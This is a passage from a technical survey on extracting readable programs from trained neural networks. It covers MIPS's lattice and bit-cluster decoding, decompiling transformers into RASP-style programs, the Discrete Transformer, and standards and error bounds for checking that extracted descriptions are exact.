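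The Jordan form is very sensitive to training errors. A matrix that only passes one value along, like the one linking c to p, has two eigenvalues of 0. An error of 0.01 in the opposite entry changes them to 0.1 and −0.1. MIPS therefore treats eigenvalues less than 0.7 apart as equal. This wide tolerance could also hide real differences, such as that between a memory that vanishes after one step (eigenvalue 0) and one that halves at each step (0.5).

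If f contains ReLU units, MIPS chooses the coordinates as if they were absent, so the weights may not become simple.

Michaud and colleagues illustrate the effect of the normalisers with a network that sums the last five numbers. The program extracted without them has five tangled update rules with constants such as 480 and −187. Applying the normalisers gives a program in which each variable passes its value to the next and the output is a + b + c + d + e. For some tasks, whether MIPS succeeded at all depended on normalising.

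### Labelling clusters with bits

When a network stores b bits, MIPS looks for 2^b clusters. The bits each cluster stands for are unknown, so MIPS tries every possible labelling and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 labellings for two bits, 40,320 for three, and about 21 trillion for four.

The clearest case is binary addition, in which the network reads two binary numbers one digit at a time, starting with the smallest place. About 10,000 hidden states formed four tight clusters at the corners of a parallelogram. The best labelling used one bit for the output digit and the other for the carry. In condensed form, with its variables renamed, the program is:

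```
digit, carry = 0, 0
for c, d in zip(s, t):
    digit, carry = carry ^ c ^ d, carry + c + d > 1
    output.append(digit)
```

The symbol ^ means XOR, so the new digit is 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1. The new carry is 1 if at least two of them are 1. To add 6 and 3, the program starts at the ones place and reads the digit pairs (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). It outputs 1, 0, 0 and 1, which is 9 in binary. This is the ripple-carry adder, a standard design in digital electronics. MIPS produced the program using only examples of sums, and Michaud and colleagues later checked it with a formal verification tool.

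### Finding a lattice

For integers, MIPS uses an "integer autoencoder", which fits a lattice h = Ak + b to the hidden states and labels each state with its integers k. Finding the steps in A is difficult when many lattice points are missing.

In one dimension, the method looks for the greatest common divisor of the gaps between points. In the earlier example of 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps from the first point are 1.5, 4.5 and 6.0. Euclid's algorithm finds their greatest common divisor by repeated division. Dividing 6.0 by 4.5 leaves a remainder of 1.5, and dividing 4.5 by 1.5 leaves no remainder, so the spacing is 1.5. The offset is partly a matter of choice, because offsets of 0.2 and 1.7 describe the same lattice with labels that differ by one.

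In two dimensions, the method uses areas. Any two difference vectors (a, b) and (c, d) span a parallelogram with area |ad − bc|, and on a lattice this area is a whole multiple of the area of the smallest cell. If the difference vectors are (2, 4), (4, 2) and (0, 6), the three pairs span areas of 12, 12 and 24, so the smallest cell appears to have area 12.

If another data point gives the difference vector (2, 1), that vector and (2, 4) span an area of only 6, and the greatest common divisor of all the areas falls to 6. The new point lies half a step along (4, 2) in the first lattice, where that lattice has no point. Sparse data can therefore make a lattice look coarser than it is. More data can correct this, but no finite sample can rule out an even finer lattice.

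The method then finds two vectors that span the smallest cell by repeating the division on the areas and applying the same operations to the vectors. With (2, 1) as a shared edge, (0, 6) spans an area of 12 and (2, 4) an area of 6. Since 12 − 2 × 6 = 0, the method calculates (0, 6) − 2 × (2, 4) = (−4, −2). This vector lies along the shared edge, so the method discards it and keeps (2, 4) and (2, 1). It then shortens the vectors by subtracting whole multiples of one from the other. Here (2, 4) − 2 × (2, 1) = (−2, 2), which is shorter than (2, 4) and still spans an area of 6 with (2, 1).

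Discarding a vector is safe only if it is a whole multiple of the shared edge. For example, if the shared edge is (2, 0), subtracting (0, 1) from (3, 1) leaves (3, 0), which is one and a half times that edge. If (3, 0) is discarded, the smallest remaining cell has an area of 2, although the areas of all the pairs have a greatest common divisor of 1. In a large data set, other vectors will usually supply the missing step.

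The same method works in higher dimensions with volumes in place of areas.

### Dealing with noise

Real hidden states do not lie exactly on a lattice, and Euclid's algorithm is sensitive to small errors. Suppose the gaps 4.5 and 6.0 are measured as 4.52 and 5.99. The first remainder is 1.47, close to the true spacing of 1.5. Dividing 4.52 by 1.47 then leaves a remainder of 0.11 instead of zero. If the algorithm continues until the remainder is exactly zero, it returns a spacing of 0.01.

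MIPS therefore stops when the remainder falls below a threshold. In this example, a threshold of 0.2 gives a spacing of 1.47, while a threshold of 2 would stop the algorithm too early and give 4.52. Errors also grow with each round of division, so MIPS takes its points from a small region of the hidden space, where the gaps are short and the algorithm needs fewer rounds.

The right threshold and region size differ between networks. MIPS tries thresholds from 0.001 to 1 with many region sizes, and chooses the lattice with the shortest description. The description length of a hidden state is

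log(1 + |k|²) + log(1 + (error / 0.0001)²),

where k is its integer label and the error is its distance from the lattice point. The first term penalises large labels, and so very fine lattices. The second penalises a poor fit. For the points 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.71, the last of which is slightly off, three descriptions compare as follows:

| Description | Labels | Cost of labels | Cost of errors | Total |
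| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step of 0.01 | 150, 300, 600, 751 | 47.5 | 0 | 47.5 |
| Step of 1.5 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 8.4 | 9.2 | 17.6 |
| A single point at 4.7 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 79.7 | 79.7 |

The step of 1.5 clearly gives the shortest description. But this rule does not help with sparse data, because the observed points may all fit a lattice that is too coarse. That lattice has smaller labels than the true one and no extra error, so its description is shorter.

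MIPS accepts a lattice if its scaled error is below a cut-off. This error is 0 for a perfect lattice and 1 when there is no structure. Michaud and colleagues found that any cut-off from 0.01 to 0.1 gave the same results.

Training with a small penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values (an L1 penalty) sometimes aligned the lattice with the axes, which made it easier to find. This is probably because the L1 penalty depends on direction. The sum is 1 for the vector (1, 0) but 1.41 after a 45-degree rotation to (0.71, 0.71), whereas ordinary weight decay penalizes both vectors equally. Michaud and colleagues mention the effect only in passing and give no measurements.

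### Why linear networks form lattices

When f is linear, MIPS can read the lattice directly from the weights. Leaving out constants, the hidden state at time t is

h_t = Vx_t + WVx_{t−1} + W²Vx_{t−2} + …

Each input is an integer, so the vectors V, WV, W²V and so on are the steps of a lattice. MIPS keeps the longest of these vectors. In the invented network above, V is (2, 1), WV is (1, 1) and W²V is (0, 0). After the inputs 3 and then 5, the hidden state is 5 × (2, 1) + 3 × (1, 1) = (13, 8), as before. The hidden states form a skewed grid, with the current and previous inputs as coordinates. Michaud and colleagues plotted such a grid for a trained network that sums the last two numbers.

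The even spacing therefore comes from the integer inputs, while training determines how many different steps generate the lattice. In an untrained network, W²V and the later vectors would generally not be zero, so each hidden state would depend on many earlier inputs. Sums of ten or twenty different steps in a plane would rarely show a clear grid. To sum the last two numbers, the network has to discard all older inputs, which leaves exactly two steps.

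More generally, the team found that networks encode n integers in n dimensions, usually along directions that are not at right angles. They suggest this is because skewed encodings far outnumber perpendicular ones, and a linear output can decode either kind. Networks that output the number from k places back needed k + 1 hidden values, one for each number they had to store.

### From tables to formulas

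Once every hidden state has a label, MIPS runs the network on its data to build tables that give the next label for each combination of current label and input, and the output for each label.

For tables of bits, MIPS first writes a formula that lists every combination giving the answer 1. Such a formula always exists but can be long. For the carry in binary addition, it lists four combinations of the three bits b, c and d. If the answer depends only on how many of the bits are 1, MIPS also writes a formula based on their sum, such as b + c + d > 1 for the carry, and keeps the shorter formula.

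For tables of integers, MIPS first tries a linear formula with rounded coefficients. If that fails, it uses the brute-force search from AI Feynman, a symbolic regression program. The search can use addition, subtraction, multiplication, remainders, absolute values and a few other operations. It tries every valid formula of up to six symbols and accepts one that matches 100 data points exactly. If the search finds none, MIPS inserts a placeholder formula, so it still produces a program, but the program gives wrong answers.

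### The programs and the score

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks, each of which turns one or two lists of 10 or 20 integers into a new list. MIPS solved 32. The journal version lists which method should find the formulas for each task, which gives this breakdown:

| Method | Tasks | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear formula | 18 | 17 |
| Boolean formula | 15 | 10 |
| Brute-force search | 27 | 5 |
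| None expected to work | 2 | 0 |

Most of MIPS's successes were on linear networks. For 23 tasks, the search found a network with linear f and g, and MIPS solved 21 of them. It solved only 11 of the other 39. The benchmark is therefore much stronger evidence that MIPS can decode lattices inherited from integer inputs than that it can decode structure created by nonlinear training.

Every network in the benchmark had already learned its task, so the score measures how well MIPS extracts programs from successful networks, not how many problems it could solve from scratch.

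The team also gave the tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model in January 2024. It solved 30, including 11 that MIPS did not, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. GPT-4 Turbo received one input list and one output list of ten numbers and had three attempts, whereas each network trained on batches of 4,096 examples for at least 10,000 steps. Because GPT-4 Turbo is now outdated, the result does not indicate how MIPS would compare with current language models.

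The extracted programs often use unfamiliar variables. In one task, the network takes a force as input, subtracts 1 for gravity, and outputs the position of a moving object. For velocity v and position y, the program keeps the variables a = 72 − v and b = 513 + y, and updates them correctly according to Newton's law. The constants appear because a lattice has no natural origin or direction, so MIPS may count a quantity backwards from an arbitrary number.

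Some programs are also more complicated than the task requires. The AND of two bits needs no memory, but the program for it has four states, two of which differ only in what the previous inputs were, a difference that never affects the output. The extra state probably arises because the network's single hidden value still depends slightly on earlier inputs.

This network is linear, so it cannot compute AND exactly. Its reported test loss, 0.0303, matches outputs of −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 for the four pairs of bits, which give the right answers only after rounding. The program MIPS extracted outputs 0 or 1 directly, so it agrees with the network's rounded answers but not its raw outputs.

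### Noise, nonlinearity and continuous variables

Michaud and colleagues describe two main causes of failure. In the first, the hidden states are close to a lattice, but MIPS assigns some of them the wrong integers because of noise and nonlinearity. This happened on the task of subtracting the absolute value of the previous number from that of the current one. A person could guess the formula from a table with a few wrong entries, but the brute-force search only accepts a formula that matches exactly. If 5% of the entries are wrong, the chance that 100 random ones are all correct is about 0.6%. The team suggests extracting the program from examples with a smaller range of numbers.

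The other cause is that some networks store information in continuous variables. The team gives this as the reason for the failures on the majority tasks, in which the network outputs whichever number has appeared most often so far. If the inputs are only zeros and ones, a program could keep an integer count of ones minus zeros. But the answer depends only on whether this count is above or below zero, so the network's values don't have to be evenly spaced. For example, the network could represent counts of 0 to 4 by 0, 1, 1.7, 2.2 and 2.5. This explanation is an inference, since the team does not describe the hidden states of these networks. The team suggests letting MIPS use floating-point variables.

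The design of MIPS may explain some other failures, although the team does not discuss these explanations. Adding in base 3 requires the formula (b + c + d) % 3, where % gives the remainder. This takes seven symbols in the search's notation, one more than the limit. The networks for bases 3, 4 and 5 had zero test loss, so noise in their outputs probably did not cause the failures. The networks for the largest and smallest number so far also had zero test loss. The search has no maximum or minimum operation, and building one in the obvious way takes about ten symbols.

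MIPS solved the task of computing the parity of the last three bits, but failed on the same task for the last four. For three bits, the network has to distinguish eight states, which three bits can label. For four, it has to distinguish 16, and MIPS would have to try 21 trillion labellings.

### Running addition with different moduli

In another group of tasks, the network adds up all the numbers so far and outputs the remainder. MIPS found the correct program, (b + a) % 3, for modulus 3, but failed for every modulus from 4 to 8. The networks were:

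| Modulus | Hidden values | Width of f | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 149 | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | 33 | No |
| 5 | 3 | 43 | No |
| 6 | 4 | 108 | No |
| 7 | 4 | 199 | No |
| 8 | 67 | 134 | No |

Michaud and colleagues do not explain this pattern, but the number of hidden values suggests a reason. All six networks have a linear output, so a network with only one hidden value can output 0, 1 and 2 accurately only if its three states are almost evenly spaced along a line, in the right order. The hidden states must therefore form a lattice whose labels are the remainders, up to a shift or a change of direction, and a short formula describes the update.

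With two or more hidden values, a linear output fixes the positions of the states in only one direction. The network can place them anywhere in the other directions, so they need not form a lattice. Even if they do, the formulas may be too long. Suppose the network for modulus 4 places its states at the corners of a parallelogram, so that two bits k₁ and k₂ represent the remainder k₁ + 2k₂. The next value of k₂ is 1 when (k₁ + 2k₂ + x) % 4 is 2 or 3, and this rule cannot be written in six symbols.

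None of the five unsolved networks had a higher test loss than the one for modulus 3, so larger output errors do not explain the failures. There could still be noise in directions that do not affect the output. Training a wider network with a single hidden value on addition modulo 4 could test the explanation. If it is right, MIPS should be able to extract (b + a) % 4 from that network.

### Work since MIPS

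Later researchers have mostly changed the network or the form of the program instead of improving the lattice finder. The transducers that Ginn and colleagues extracted in 2026 keep a table of transitions between clusters, which suits letters better than integers. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer whose internal choices become discrete during training, so there is no need to find a lattice afterwards. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) describes networks that learn executable circuits from examples of relations, such as whether one point in a graph can be reached from another within six steps. The circuit for that task reuses two circuits learned earlier, for paths of up to two steps and up to four steps.

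## Extracting programs from transformers

MIPS labels the single hidden state of a recurrent network. A transformer has no such state, so a program that describes it needs a different form. Two papers from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 obtain such programs in opposite ways. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, train ordinary small transformers and then search their weights for a program. Zhang and colleagues instead force the transformer's internal choices to become discrete during training.

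### A language that mirrors attention

Both papers build on RASP, a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed to do for transformers what finite automata do for recurrent networks. RASP operations work on a whole sequence at once. This program reverses its input:

```
opposite = length - indices - 1
flip = select(indices, opposite, ==)
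reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For the input "hey", `indices` is 0, 1, 2 and `length` is 3 at every position, so `opposite` is 2, 1, 0. The `select` line builds a table with one row per output position. Each row marks the input positions whose index equals that row's value of `opposite`, so the first row marks only the y. The `aggregate` line then copies the marked letters, which gives "yeh". If a row marks several positions that hold numbers, `aggregate` returns the average of those numbers.

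An attention step usually has several heads, each with its own weights. A head scores every pair of positions, as `select` does, and uses the scores to mix information, as `aggregate` does. Feed-forward steps correspond to operations on each position separately, such as the subtraction in the first line. RASP has no loops that depend on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

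Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer on a counting task for which they had written a RASP program. The transformer reached 99.9% accuracy with attention patterns like the program's, but the training had rewarded those patterns directly. The result shows that gradient descent can learn the program, but not that it would do so without that reward.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Researchers can use it to test interpretation methods on networks whose programs they already know. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) describes training a model to recover RASP code from transformer weights, using randomly generated programs and their compiled weights as training data. Ordinary training may not produce weights like a compiler's, so this approach does not show whether trained transformers contain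 short programs.

There is an indirect reason to expect that some transformers contain short programs. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) introduced a restricted version of RASP to study which tasks transformers can learn on short inputs and then perform on longer ones. It proposed that they can do this when a short program in this language solves the task at every length. If such transformers succeed because they contain the short program, it should be possible to extract it.

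### Rewriting a transformer as a program

Huang and colleagues translate a trained transformer into D-RASP, a dialect of RASP in which attention weights can take any value between 0 and 1. At each position, the transformer starts with the hidden state

h = E·token + P·pos.

Here token and pos are one-hot vectors, which contain a single 1 and otherwise zeros, and the columns of E and P are the learned vectors for tokens and positions. An attention head scores how strongly position i should draw on an earlier position j by computing hᵢᵀQᵀKhⱼ, where Q and K are weight matrices. Substituting the sum for h turns this score into four terms, one of which is

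tokenᵢᵀ(EᵀQᵀKE)tokenⱼ.

The matrix in brackets has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. If its entry for 9 and 10 is 5, a current token of 9 adds 5 to the score of any earlier token 10. D-RASP writes each term as a `select` line with such a matrix. The rows and columns of these matrices correspond only to tokens or positions, so their size does not depend on the network's number of hidden dimensions.

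Layer normalisation complicates the extraction. It subtracts a vector's mean from each entry and divides the results by their standard deviation, so both (1, 3) and (2, 6) become (−1, 1). Because the divisor depends on the whole vector, the token and position parts can't be normalised separately and then added. Huang and colleagues make the operation linear by replacing the divisor with a learned constant. They prove that if this replacement changes nothing, a D-RASP program reproduces the transformer's outputs exactly. In real networks the replacement is an approximation, so the program reproduces the altered network's outputs exactly but only approximates the original's.

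The program is also extremely long, at 16,201,616 lines. Each head creates a new variable from every existing one, because the information it moves could have come from any of them. With four heads, the two starting variables become 10 after the first attention step. Splitting the feed-forward step into a separate part for each variable doubles them to 20, and the next three layers raise the number to 200, 2,000 and 20,000. The program also needs a `select` line for each head and pair of variables, which adds 4 × 2,000², or 16 million, lines in the fourth layer. Splitting the feed-forward steps is an approximation, and without it the same counting rule gives 331,700 lines.

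### Pruning the program

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues attach a gate to each connection in the network. Closing a gate replaces the signal with a learned constant, which carries no information about the input. They train the gates to keep the outputs close to the original ones, with a penalty for each open gate. They prune in three stages, without ever writing out the full program. They first prune connections between whole heads and feed-forward steps, then split the surviving connections into separate paths and prune those, and finally prune individual `select` terms.

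The program with 16,201,616 lines came from a four-layer transformer trained to find the most frequent letter in a string, and pruning reduced it to three lines. One line averages the one-hot token vectors over the whole string. For "banana" the average is 1/2 for a, 1/3 for n and 1/6 for b, ignoring the markers around the input. Another line uses these shares as scores for the possible answers, and the last turns them into probabilities. A one-layer transformer, whose unpruned program had only 56 lines, gave an equivalent result.

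Huang and colleagues then try to replace the remaining tables and feed-forward steps with standard operations, such as "attend to the same token" or "attend to the position before". This works for 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the tables that produce output scores and 19% of the feed-forward steps, so a person still has to interpret most of each program. They train the other tables further to push their entries towards zero and then towards whole numbers. Near-integer entries in these tables are therefore partly a result of this extra training, unlike the near-binary weights that Swaroop measured directly.

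### Sorting, copying and counting brackets

The program for sorting a list shows how a graded vector becomes a discrete choice. In condensed form, with its variables renamed, it is:

```
larger = aggregate(select(token, token, A), token)
choice = harden(larger)
prediction = softmax(choice)
```

Given the list 10, 15, 4, 9, the transformer should write 4, 9, 10, 15 and then an end marker. After it writes 9, the table A gives the highest scores to numbers slightly above 9, so the head puts most of its weight on 10 and less on 15. The result might be a vector with 0.8 for 10 and 0.2 for 15 (invented values). The feed-forward step turns this into a nearly one-hot vector, with a high value only for 10, which the transformer writes next. After 15 there is no larger number, so the attention spreads over many positions, and the feed-forward step favours the end marker when its input is this diffuse.

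Ordinary training produced this hardening step, but the step comes just before the output, where the loss directly rewards a high score for one token and low scores for the others. It is therefore weak evidence that hidden states elsewhere become discrete. The name `harden` is also Huang and colleagues' interpretation, based on inspecting sample inputs. Their library contains an exact hardening operation, but substituting it for this step failed, probably because the step also has to produce the end marker.

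For copying a list without repeated tokens, standard operations could replace every part of the program. One attention step stores at each position the token before it. The next step finds the earlier position whose stored token equals the current token, and outputs that position's own token. For example, when copying 14, 23, 6, 9, a transformer that has just written 23 finds the position preceded by 23 and writes 6.

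Another program handles brackets nested up to four deep, written as `a` for opening and `b` for closing. It averages the tokens so far, including the start marker, to get each token's share. After `aab`, the shares are 1/4 for the marker, 1/2 for `a` and 1/4 for `b`. There is always exactly one marker, so its share serves as the unit. The shares of `a` and `b` differ by one unit, so the depth is 1. A feed-forward step allows another opening bracket only while the difference is below four units. One level of depth corresponds to 1/4 here but to less than 1/100 in the longest strings, so the network tracks an integer without placing it on a point lattice of fixed spacing.

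### How closely the programs match

Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the program and the transformer make the same prediction at every scored position. Huang and colleagues consider a decompilation successful if its match accuracy is at least 90% on random inputs of up to 150 tokens. The programs averaged 93% after the first stage of pruning and 95% at the end. For some models, the later replacements reduced match accuracy, in one case from 92% to 80% and in another from 94% to 86%.

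A program that often matches a transformer's outputs does not necessarily describe its mechanism. The final sorting program matched its transformer on 90% of lists, but the transformer sorted at least 97.8% correctly in every range of list lengths, so any correct sorting routine would match it more often. The extracted program is more informative about the mechanism than such a routine because each line comes from particular weights and pruning tested how much the discarded parts affected the outputs.

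### Longer inputs and extractable programs

Huang and colleagues trained their transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. For 8 of 11 algorithmic tasks, they found a transformer that stayed accurate on the longer inputs, and they decompiled all 8. For the other three tasks (parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols), the best transformers did not generalise, and decompilation failed. On parity, accuracy fell from 94% at the training lengths to 63% on the longest strings, whereas van Rossem and Saxe's recurrent network generalised on the same task.

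The link was weaker for formal languages. Transformers generalised on 14 of 17 languages, and decompilation succeeded for nine of those 14 and for none of the other three. In the five cases where the transformer generalised but decompilation failed, the transformer relied on layer normalisation in a way that no constant divisor could reproduce. These five failures have no obvious relation to the difficulty of the language. The method worked for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep but not for 3, so details of the individual network probably matter.

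Huang and colleagues also found exceptions when they repeated the training with ten random starts per task. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, they decompiled two transformers, although none of the ten met their threshold for generalisation. On a task that involves copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled. The number that generalised equalled the number that could be decompiled on five of the eight tasks.

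Part of the link may come from how Huang and colleagues define success. A program has to match the transformer on long inputs too, including its mistakes, and those mistakes may follow no short rule. To check this, they took six transformers that were nearly perfect at the training lengths but failed on longer inputs, and required a match only at the training lengths. Decompilation then worked for three. The other three had no short program even where their answers were almost always right, which supports a real difference in mechanism.

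The mechanism can also change after accuracy has levelled off. In one transformer trained to copy strings without repeated pairs, an early checkpoint matched the current and previous tokens separately and added the scores. By the end of training, it combined three neighbouring tokens into one joint variable, although its accuracy was essentially the same. This transformer became more complicated, whereas Merrill and Tsilivis's recurrent networks became simpler after their accuracy levelled off.

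### A transformer built to become discrete

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) restricted the transformer before training so that they would not have to search for a program afterwards. In their design, every variable takes one of a fixed number of values and has its own coordinates in the hidden state. Each attention head reads chosen variables and copies a value from exactly one position, and each feed-forward step is a lookup table. During training, the model learns probabilities for all these choices, and the choices gradually become more certain. The researchers then keep the most likely choices and convert the network into a Python program that behaves identically.

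A program converted exactly from a network keeps the network's errors. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) found inputs on which such programs fail despite scoring 100% on randomly sampled tests.

Zhang and colleagues' Discrete Transformer extends this approach from categories to numbers. Its hidden state at each position is a list of separate numbers, starting with the input. Every component reads a few numbers from the list and appends its result, so later results cannot overwrite or mix with earlier ones. An ordinary transformer instead adds results together in the same vector.

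To choose which number to read, a component gives each one a score and converts the scores into weights. A temperature controls how evenly it spreads the weights. For three numbers with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the basic formula gives:

| Temperature | Weight on each number |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 37%, 33%, 30% |
| 1 | 67%, 24%, 9% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.99% on the first |

During training, the temperature falls from 10 to 0.1. At first each component reads a blend of numbers, so gradient descent can compare the options. By the end, each component's input is almost entirely one number. The actual method also adds random noise and gradually switches to a formula that can give weights of exactly zero. Attention heads choose positions in the same way and copy a single number from the chosen position.

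To extract a program, Zhang and colleagues test whether each attention head always copies from a fixed distance back, or whether it copies the largest or smallest number in a recent window. They accept a hypothesis if it fits the head's behaviour at enough positions. Each feed-forward component normally has only two inputs and one output, so they can use symbolic regression to search for its formula. They then work backwards from the output, substituting these rules and formulas until only the original inputs remain.

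For the parity of the last two bits, the raw program contains constants such as 3.57 and −0.41. Expanding it and rounding the coefficients gives x + y − 2xy, where x and y are the current and previous bits. This equals 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ, which is the correct parity.

### Comparison with MIPS

Zhang and colleagues compared the extracted programs with published results for MIPS on 24 integer tasks and added five tasks with continuous values:

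| Task | MIPS accuracy | Discrete Transformer accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum or difference of the last two numbers; running sum | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Motion of a free body, under gravity or on a spring | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Maximum, minimum, equality, parity or absolute difference of the last two numbers; absolute value | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AND, OR, NOT and XOR of bits | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Running parity of ones or zeros; running sum modulo 3; running dot product modulo 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
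| Binary addition | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Balanced parentheses | Not perfect | 0.98 |
| Binary division by 3 | Not perfect | 0.67 |
| Motion in a magnetic field | Not perfect | 0.02 |
| Moving average, free fall, linear drop, quadratic drop, damped oscillator | Not applicable | Typical errors below 0.01 |

MIPS was perfect on 21 of the integer tasks and the Discrete Transformer on 20, so the Discrete Transformer's main advantage is that it can handle continuous values. Zhang and colleagues left out more than half of the original MIPS benchmark, including running addition with moduli from 4 to 8, on which MIPS failed. They excluded tasks whose rules their symbolic regression could not express.

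The programs are also less general than the scores suggest. All sequences had ten inputs and ten outputs, and the program for the running sum adds the current number to the one nine places back. This fits a layout in which the outputs follow the inputs, since the next input to add is then nine places before the latest total. With 12 inputs, the program would add the wrong number. MIPS's programs, by contrast, are loops that work on sequences of any length.

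The program for the running sum modulo 3 contains no remainder operation either. It uses a sum of fractions. If the previous remainder and the new input add up to 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, this formula rounds to the correct remainder (0, 1, 2, 0 or 1). If they add up to 5, it rounds to 1 instead of 2. With inputs from 0 to 2, the total never reaches 5, so a test on such inputs cannot distinguish this formula from the MIPS program, (b + a) % 3.

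Limiting each feed-forward component to two inputs made formulas easier to find but training harder. A small two-layer version failed on the parity of the last three bits, although it could in principle combine two bits and then add the third. It succeeded when Zhang and colleagues allowed three inputs per component.

### Imposed and spontaneous discreteness

The Discrete Transformer learned what to compute slightly before its structure became discrete. Zhang and colleagues tracked the loss of the blended network, the extra loss from forcing every component to use only its top choice, and the share of top choices that matched the final ones. The blended loss fell first, and the extra loss fell later, as the top choices settled. The delay was clearest on harder tasks such as motion on a spring. The network could therefore solve a task while still reading blends of several numbers. The timing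 depends on the temperature schedule, so it does not show that an ordinary transformer would later become discrete.

The falling temperature forces the one-hot choices, so they are not evidence about ordinary training. They do show that discrete solutions exist and that gradient descent can reach them under this pressure. The design also influences which solution training reaches. The Discrete Transformer normally found the larger of two numbers using arithmetic in its feed-forward components. When Zhang and colleagues removed those components, it instead used an attention head that copied the larger number. In the spring task, the network learned a different but equivalent equation when they hid the two most recent outputs.

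Huang and colleagues' results are better evidence of what ordinary training produces, although they trained with many settings and kept the transformers that generalised best. Their programs combine discrete and graded elements. In copying, attention falls almost entirely on a single position, which fits van Rossem and Saxe's tentative finding that attention patterns merge more clearly than hidden states. In counting brackets, the important quantities are fractions that vary with the string's length. The discrete tokens in the programs, like the fillers in DISCOVER, come from the input.

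### Obstacles in language models

Huang and colleagues did not apply their method to large language models. They doubt that a short program could describe a whole model trained on text that reflects everything from grammar to world knowledge, but suggest that models may contain short programs for particular tasks. Their copying program has the same form as an induction head, a pair of attention steps that other researchers have found in language models. DISCOVER's replacements in GPT-OSS were also limited to particular tasks.

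Scale is another obstacle. The unpruned program for the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, would have more than 10³² lines by Huang and colleagues' counting rule. Pruning in stages avoids writing out all these lines, but it helps only if the early stages can remove most connections. GPT-2 also has about 50,000 tokens, so a single table covering every pair of tokens would have 2.5 billion entries. Most newer models also encode positions differently from the GPT-2 design that the method assumes. Layer normalisation may be less of a problem, since Baroni and colleagues showed in 2025 that fine-tuning can make it linear in GPT-2 models with little loss of performance.

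*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) describes how a language model can write Python programs that predict an individual attention head's pattern from the text. Fewer than 1,000 programs covered the heads of GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by an average of 16% in the best case. The programs replace only the head's choice of which positions to attend to, which RASP would write as `select`. The original weights still do the rest of the computation.

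## Tests of whether an extracted description is exact

Extraction studies set very different standards for success. From weakest to strongest, the main ones are:

1. The hidden states have the geometry that the description predicts.
2. The network behaves the same when researchers replace some of its internal values with values from the description.
3. The description and the network agree on a sample of inputs.
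4. They agree on all inputs up to some length.
5. A proof covers every input.

The order is not strict, because the second standard concerns the inside of the network and the last three can concern only its outputs.

Power and colleagues' loops and Doimo's density peaks meet the geometric standard. Nanda and colleagues' formulas for single units, Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix, Grant and colleagues' copied counts and DISCOVER's replacements passed substitution tests, but only approximately. Most extraction studies rely on samples, including those of Omlin and Giles, Weiss and colleagues, and Merrill and Tsilivis, as well as MIPS and the Discrete Transformer. Huang and colleagues accept a program that matches its transformer on 90% of sampled inputs. Giles and colleagues compared their extracted automaton with their networks on all strings up to length 15 and found disagreement on a small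 share. Friedman and colleagues' programs match their networks on every input by construction.

### What a sample can establish

If a program and a network agree on all N random inputs tested, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 3/N of all such inputs. A MIPS test batch has 65,536 examples, which gives a limit of about 0.0046%. There are 1,048,576 pairs of ten-digit binary numbers, so a program with a perfect test score could still disagree with the network on about 48 of them.

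Michaud and colleagues also accepted a network if it scored 100% on at least one test batch. A network that fails on one example in 65,536 has a 37% chance of passing a given batch and a 99% chance of passing at least one of ten.

Running the adder network on all 1,048,576 pairs of ten-digit binary numbers would establish whether the extracted description is exact for inputs of that length. But each extra digit multiplies the number of pairs by four, so there are about 1.1 trillion pairs of 20-digit numbers. Proving that the description is exact for inputs of any length requires an argument about how the network updates its state.

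### When rounding stays correct

Suppose a description rounds each hidden state of a recurrent network to the nearest point of a lattice, then updates that point's integer label by a formula. Let s be the smallest distance between two lattice points, and let e(t) be the distance at time t between the hidden state and the correct lattice point. Rounding gives the correct label as long as e(t) is less than s/2.

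Two things contribute to the next error. Even when the network starts exactly on a lattice point, its update may miss the next correct point by up to η. The update also multiplies any existing error by at most L. Together, these give

e(t+1) ≤ L e(t) + η.

Starting from zero error, the bound is η after one step, η(1 + L) after two and η(1 + L + L²) after three. If L is below 1, the sum stays below η/(1 − L) for ever. Rounding is therefore always safe if η/(1 − L) is less than s/2. With s = 1 and η = 0.001, the argument gives these guarantees:

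| L | Bound on the error | Steps guaranteed correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Stays below 0.002 | Unlimited |
| 0.99 | Stays below 0.1 | Unlimited |
| 0.999 | Rises towards 1 | 692 |
| 1 | Rises by 0.001 per step | About 500 |
| 1.1 | Grows faster and faster | 41 |
| 2 | Roughly doubles each step | 8 |

A linear network that keeps a running total has L = 1. Adding the same input to the totals 3 and 4 must give new totals that are also one step apart, so the update cannot shrink the distance between them. Because the update is linear, it does not shrink small errors either. On a test sequence of 20 numbers, the error would be at most 0.02, which is too small to notice.

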